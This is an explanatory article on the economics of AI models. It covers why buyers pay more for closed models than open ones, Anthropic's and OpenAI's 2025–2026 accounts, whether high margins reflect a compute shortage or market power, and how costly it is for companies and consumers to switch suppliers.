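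Some customers paid more for a model that scored lower on tests. In the summer of 2025, Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% against 67%) and programming (52% against 46%) at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 was used far more.

Nagle and Yue calculated what would happen if users of closed models switched to open ones wherever a better and cheaper one was available. Average prices would fall by about 70%, which they estimated would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handled only about 1% of the market, and assumes that the open models would use no more tokens than the closed ones. Customers could also have saved some of this money by switching to newer closed models. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

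Later data are mixed. Demirer and colleagues show open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling to 25% by December as a closed programming model from xAI became popular. (Their introduction gives a share below 30% throughout, so the August peak is uncertain.) In 2026 Chinese models, most of them open, led on OpenRouter, but open models received only 4% of business spending in Menlo Ventures' figures. Closed models therefore received about 96%, the same share as in Nagle and Yue's data a year earlier.

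#### Why buyers pay more

Quality on hard tasks probably explains most of this spending. Suppose a frontier model costs $7 a task and succeeds nine times in ten, while a cheap model costs 70 cents and succeeds eight times in ten. If each failure wastes $100 of an engineer's time, the average total cost per task is $17 with the frontier model and $20.70 with the cheap one. If a failure costs only $1, the totals are $7.10 and $0.90. This fits the difference between programming and translation, and the longer lag of open models on private tests.

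Inertia is a more plausible explanation than quality for the continued use of GPT-4.1 after better, cheaper models became available. A company may have tuned its prompts to one model or not noticed a better one. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63–88% less than comparable closed ones after adjusting for price and benchmark scores, but they could not separate the causes.

Worries about trust and legal risk are harder to measure. A company that buys from an established seller can hold it responsible when something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that thought an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model might send data abroad even when it ran on local machines. Better information could remove these fears. The threat of American sanctions on Chinese developers is a more reasonable worry, and gives a cautious legal department grounds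 to avoid Kimi however well it performs.

If buyers pay more for closed models mainly because the models are better, closed models can stay expensive for as long as they keep their lead. If inertia or misunderstanding matters more, the premium could outlast the lead for a while and then shrink as buyers learn.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its stock-market filing on 2 November 2026. The table uses figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

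| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on compute it bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. The figures only partly support this. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, so the excluded items account for the whole swing from profit to loss. The expensive compute shows up in the adjusted margin, which fell from 19% to 15%, a drop worth about $700 million at the third quarter's revenue.

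Contractual discounts and price reductions on new models cost Anthropic nearly as much, reducing its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, its revenue would have been $17.6 billion, so they lowered the average price by about 3.4% in three months. That is a very mild price war, although it came before November's 20% cut.

The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rises, so does that of the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss, which has almost no bearing on whether it sells tokens at a profit. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts such charges at $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first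 nine months of the year.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion and spending of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes these figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.03 at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The periods differ, and OpenAI also pays to serve many people who use ChatGPT for free.

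Google's accounts contain less information about its models. Sales of Gemini through its API count towards the profit of Google's cloud business, but the cost of training Gemini does not. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that the company records shared AI research under a separate heading, which came to $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

#### High gross margins and company losses

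Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had reached the mid-60s, up from 38% in 2025. In 2024 it was −94%, meaning Anthropic spent $1.94 to serve each dollar of sales. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's overall gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter. Both estimates come from firms that sell research to investors, and they may count different costs.

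A loss of about half a billion dollars is possible at either margin. At 60%, Anthropic would have had $10.2 billion left from its third-quarter revenue after serving customers, and would have spent $10.7 billion on everything else, including research, training and staff. At 44%, it would have had $7.5 billion left and spent $8 billion. That other spending includes the cost of the next model, as in Amodei's invented accounts, and if Dwarkesh Patel is right, much of it is not really optional.

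### Who gets the rest of the money

Much of what customers pay goes to the owners of data centres. Close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in the year went to Microsoft. Microsoft's share alone was more than OpenAI's entire revenue, and investors covered the gap between revenue and spending.

Chip makers are paid even earlier, often before a data centre has served any customers. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026, as reported by Bogaart and colleagues. This is about seven times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their third-quarter rate. Not all of the spending is for AI, but if demand disappoints, the cloud companies will be left with chips they have already paid for.

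Customers gain from lower prices, but sellers' accounts don't show this gain. A billion input tokens from GPT-4 cost $30,000 in 2023. After a thousandfold fall in price, equally good answers cost $30. A company that would still have paid the old price keeps the difference, unless competition forces it to pass the saving on to its own customers.

### A shortage of compute or lasting market power

High margins can come from a shortage of compute or from weak competition, and the two look alike while the shortage lasts. In the earlier Cournot example, the price was 100 minus the quantity, and each unit cost 20 to serve. If the world's chips can serve only 40 units, the price is 60 whether one firm controls them or a hundred do. A monopolist with unlimited capacity would also choose that price. If capacity rises to 80 units, a hundred competing firms would charge about 20, while three firms competing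 as in Cournot's model would charge 40.

There are good signs of a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Bogaart and colleagues caution that direct comparisons are difficult. The premium Anthropic pays for short-term compute is firmer evidence because it comes from contracts.

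Comparing those contracts with today's rents also gives a way to divide the margin. Suppose a megawatt of compute brings in $50 million a year, costs $12.5 million under an old contract and would cost $30 million to rent today. The laboratory keeps $37.5 million, a gross margin of 75%. Of this, $17.5 million comes from signing before compute became scarce, and the other $20 million comes from having a model that earns more than today's rent. When the old contract ends, only the $20 million remains, and the margin falls to 40%. The division is not exact, because today's rents partly reflect how much the leading laboratories can afford to pay.

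A chip shortage alone does not explain why closed models cost more than open ones. Both run on the same scarce chips, but in the summer of 2025 open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens on OpenRouter and closed models $1.86. Closed models may need more computing per token, which would explain some of the gap. The price cuts of November 2026 are also odd if compute is very scarce, since a firm that can't serve all its customers has little reason to charge them less. Anthropic may have cut prices because it found cheaper ways to run its models or wanted faster growth before its listing.

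The best test will come when compute becomes cheaper to rent. If token prices fall too, a shortage of compute was holding them up, but if the leading models stay expensive, their sellers have market power. Prices for individual models would show how long that power lasts. If a laboratory can keep charging $40 per million output tokens after several rivals offer equally good models for less, customers are paying for something other than a lead in quality.

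Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected compute payments. Anthropic expects the new long-term capacity to replace its expensive short-term contracts, which would raise its margin if compute stays scarce. If the shortage ends, it will still owe the prices it agreed to in 2026, while a rival that waited can rent compute for less.

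## Whether customers can switch

If the leading models are nearly interchangeable, their sellers need another way to keep customers from leaving for a lower price. Narayanan and Kapur call the cost of switching between APIs minimal, which is true of connecting to a new API, but an application often needs weeks of further work before it performs as well with the new model.

### Replacing the model in an application

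A program that uses a model through an API sends a request to a web address, with an access key, the model's name and the text to work on. Many sellers accept nearly the same format, so an engineer may only have to change a few settings to switch, as the trade publication VKTR points out. Many companies also send all their requests through a gateway, where a program called a router picks a model for each request by price, speed or difficulty. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select the relevant background, then sends the prompt to a larger one (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*).

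Adapting the application is harder, because engineers write its instructions, tools and tests to suit how one model behaves. A company that has trained the old model further on its own examples has to repeat that training on the new one. PayPal now does less of this training for that reason. Security staff may also have to approve the new supplier.

In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Of those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% needed almost none. 45% either had to rework the application because the results got worse or went back to the old model.

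Executives who haven't tried to switch AI suppliers may underestimate the difficulty. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, reports that 89% of 542 American executives thought they could switch within four weeks. Two thirds had attempted a move, and 58% of those said it failed or took much more effort than expected. The survey comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI systems and benefits when companies worry about lock-in.

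Even the same open-weight model can behave differently at different hosting companies. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found almost no correlation between a host's price and its accuracy (0.05). Some cheap hosts matched the best one and other cheap hosts were much less accurate, so a customer has to test them.

### How often customers leave

OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers a month in early 2026, according to Kharazian. At that rate, 61% remain after a year, whereas more than 99% of cloud customers stay with their provider. Few AI customers were replacing one company with the other, since 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

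That may have changed in the spring. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses using at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic used both. Given April's adoption rates, this implies that about 66% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

Large companies spread their work even more widely. In a16z's survey, 81% were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But individual applications tend to stay with one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications in OpenRouter's data up to April 2026 used more than one model in a month, although OpenRouter makes changing models very easy. A laboratory that falls behind can therefore lose a company's new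 projects well before it loses the old ones.

Closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures don't cover quite the same models, but the drop is large enough to show that customers who can switch easily will do so. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, however, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) expects large companies with tested systems to be slower.

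#### Consumers

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The four sellers kept between 20% and 45% of their subscribers for a year. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a median of 91% for business software, though that figure measures revenue rather than subscribers.

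Some people who cancelled probably went back to a free version, so low retention does not always mean a rival gained a customer. But switching rose around major model releases, and Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers care much less about which service they have than about having one at all.

CBS News reports a more optimistic finding from the bank PNC, that subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. The two results are compatible. With an average of seven months, only about 16% of subscribers would remain after a year if the same share cancelled every month. More would remain if PNC's average includes subscriptions still running.

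Many people try several assistants but rely on one. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different ones for different tasks. People who pay for two assistants may be more likely to drop one. The data company YipitData found that, among people who paid for ChatGPT in December 2025, 72.5% of those who also paid for Claude still had ChatGPT six months later, compared with 80.4% of those who didn't.

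### From tokens to digital workers

Narayanan and Kapur expect the laboratories to escape price competition by selling things that are harder to replace than a model. The first step is products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. The next is software that works directly in a company's records, and the last is the "digital worker", an agent that does a job as an employee would. A seller of digital workers can compete for what companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. Laboratories are also sending engineers into companies to redesign how people work there.

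OpenAI already earns most of its money from products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) puts ChatGPT subscriptions at about 66% of its revenue in early 2026. Anthropic still relied mainly on its API at that time, though Claude Code was growing very fast.

Stored memory is one source of lock-in. Users have less to explain to an assistant that keeps their past conversations and uploaded files. A participant in the interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Google's Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about his love of birds, and giving another model the same information would have taken too much effort. A business can build up much more of this material, including document collections, saved instructions and its own tests.

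Integration with company systems makes an assistant more useful and harder to replace. According to the consultancy Fideres, Microsoft's Copilot can work live across Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants can mostly only read from those programs. OpenAI, with its company knowledge feature, and Anthropic, with Claude Cowork, are trying to integrate their assistants into companies' work without owning the office software. Salesforce, Workday and SAP hold much of the data these products need, and have little reason to let an AI lab take over their customer relationships.

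An agent can also learn how a company works, including who must approve a refund and which customers get exceptions. Narayanan and Kapur's example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 to work alongside teams. They argue that if employees stop keeping this knowledge themselves and the company can't export it, the agent "effectively cannot be fired". This is the most speculative part of their argument, and they expect companies to resist becoming this dependent.

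Contracts can bind a customer for several years or require it to spend a minimum amount. Microsoft can also add Copilot when a customer renews its office software, so the customer doesn't have to approve a new supplier. Anthropic has few long-term contracts with its large customers so far.

Habit and attachment can also discourage switching. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who liked its personality protested until the company brought it back. Buyers often can't judge the quality of work such as advice, even after receiving it, so they may stay with a brand they trust.

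However, selling a product does not by itself create lock-in. ChatGPT is a product with a memory, yet consumers still cancel often. Coding tools may be even easier to replace, because the finished code stays in the customer's own files. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching to OpenAI's Codex minimal. Lock-in seems to depend mainly on whether the seller holds something the customer would have to rebuild.

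### What leaving would cost one company

Suppose a company spends $7 million a year on models, the average in a16z's survey, and buys them all from one supplier. A rival offers equally good models for 20% less, which would save $1.4 million a year. To switch, the company would have to adapt ten applications, and 2,000 of its employees use the current supplier's agents. The amounts of work and the wages below are assumptions, but the share that needs rework comes from VentureBeat's survey.

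| Cost of leaving | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the applications | 10 applications × 2 engineers × 6 weeks × $5,000 | $600,000 |
| Rework where results get worse | 45% of the above | $270,000 |
| Security approval and training | assumed | $200,000 |
| Lost memory | 2,000 employees × 10 hours × $60 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | | $2,270,000 |

The move pays for itself after about 19 months. If the company used only the API and had no memory to lose, the move would pay for itself in nine months. A manager might doubt that the price gap will last that long, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's November price cut in eight days. The company could instead use the rival's offer to bargain for a discount, or keep its old applications with its current supplier and give the rival its new projects. A rival that expected to keep the company as a customer for years might pay for the move.

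A larger discount changes the decision. At half the old price, the company would recover its costs in under eight months.

### Why the laboratories may not get the lock-in

Microsoft, Google and other software firms already have the customers the laboratories want. In a16z's survey, 65% of companies preferred an established supplier's AI product when one was available, and Microsoft's Copilot was ahead of ChatGPT for workplace chat. That preference may not last if a better product appears. In an earlier a16z survey, software developers' rating of Copilot dropped 48 points after they tried Cursor, a coding tool from a start-up. If the established firms keep their customers, lock-in could be strong without benefiting OpenAI or Anthropic.

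AI agents can also do some of the migration work. Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that this lets small businesses negotiate harder with their suppliers. In the example, agents that did three quarters of the adaptation and rework would cut the cost of that work from $870,000 to about $220,000, and the company would recover its costs in 14 months instead of 19. Agents would help less with the lost memory if the old supplier refused to hand it over. If the company could also take the memory with it, it would recover its costs in less than four months.

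Customers can ask for portability before they sign, and Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced buyers to demand it. In Flanigan's survey, 26% of the executives named easier data transfers as the best way to reduce lock-in. Companies can also keep the knowledge in-house. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, Messer (2026) advises them to rent the model but own the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use.

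In the economic model of Xu and colleagues, a developer also finds it harder to keep a customer who can reuse its experience with another language model. They find that forcing a developer to be fully open can backfire, because the developer may give up on keeping the customer and charge a higher fee while it can. The customer then invests less in its application. This problem can disappear when the customer can reuse its experience elsewhere.

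### Concerns for competition authorities

Fideres works on competition claims, so it stands to gain if authorities and courts take up its concerns. Its first concern is that a business can become locked in to one model after building workflows and custom agents and training staff around it. Fideres accepts that AI tools might weaken this lock-in by converting workflows from one system to another.

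It also raises the concern that companies active at several stages, from chips to consumer apps, will favour their own models. Italy's competition authority has already imposed interim measures on Meta over its treatment of rival AI services on WhatsApp, and Amazon has tried to block a shopping agent made by Perplexity.

The third concern is price-parity clauses, which would forbid a shop from selling more cheaply elsewhere than through an AI agent. Suppose a shop sells a kettle for $100 through an agent that takes a 10% commission. The shop could charge $90 on its own website and earn the same, but the clause would stop it. A rival agent that took only 5% couldn't offer a lower price either, so it would have trouble attracting shoppers. No agent is yet known to impose such a clause, and Fideres says it is unclear how one would work. Fideres thinks that existing law covers all three concerns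 but that authorities may act too slowly.

### Many models, few products

Tokens could become a commodity while a few companies dominate the products built on them. A bank might route its document searches to whichever of a dozen models is cheapest that day, but still depend on one company's agents to process its loans. The forecasts of thin margins and of a few profitable sellers would then both be partly right, the first about searches and the second about agents.

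This outcome requires the laboratories to keep selling their best models to companies whose products compete with their own. Cursor can combine models from several developers only as long as those developers let it. Narayanan and Kapur cite a prediction by Nathan Lambert that the leading laboratories will let their API businesses decline to protect more profitable products. Independent product makers would then have to use weaker models, and the laboratories' position in the product market would strengthen their position in the model market.

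The usual measures of concentration could miss much of the difficulty of switching. A market with four equal sellers of digital workers would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, well below the current figure for business API use. But a company that used one seller's agents for its loan processing would benefit little from the other three sellers unless it could take what the agents had learned to a new supplier.
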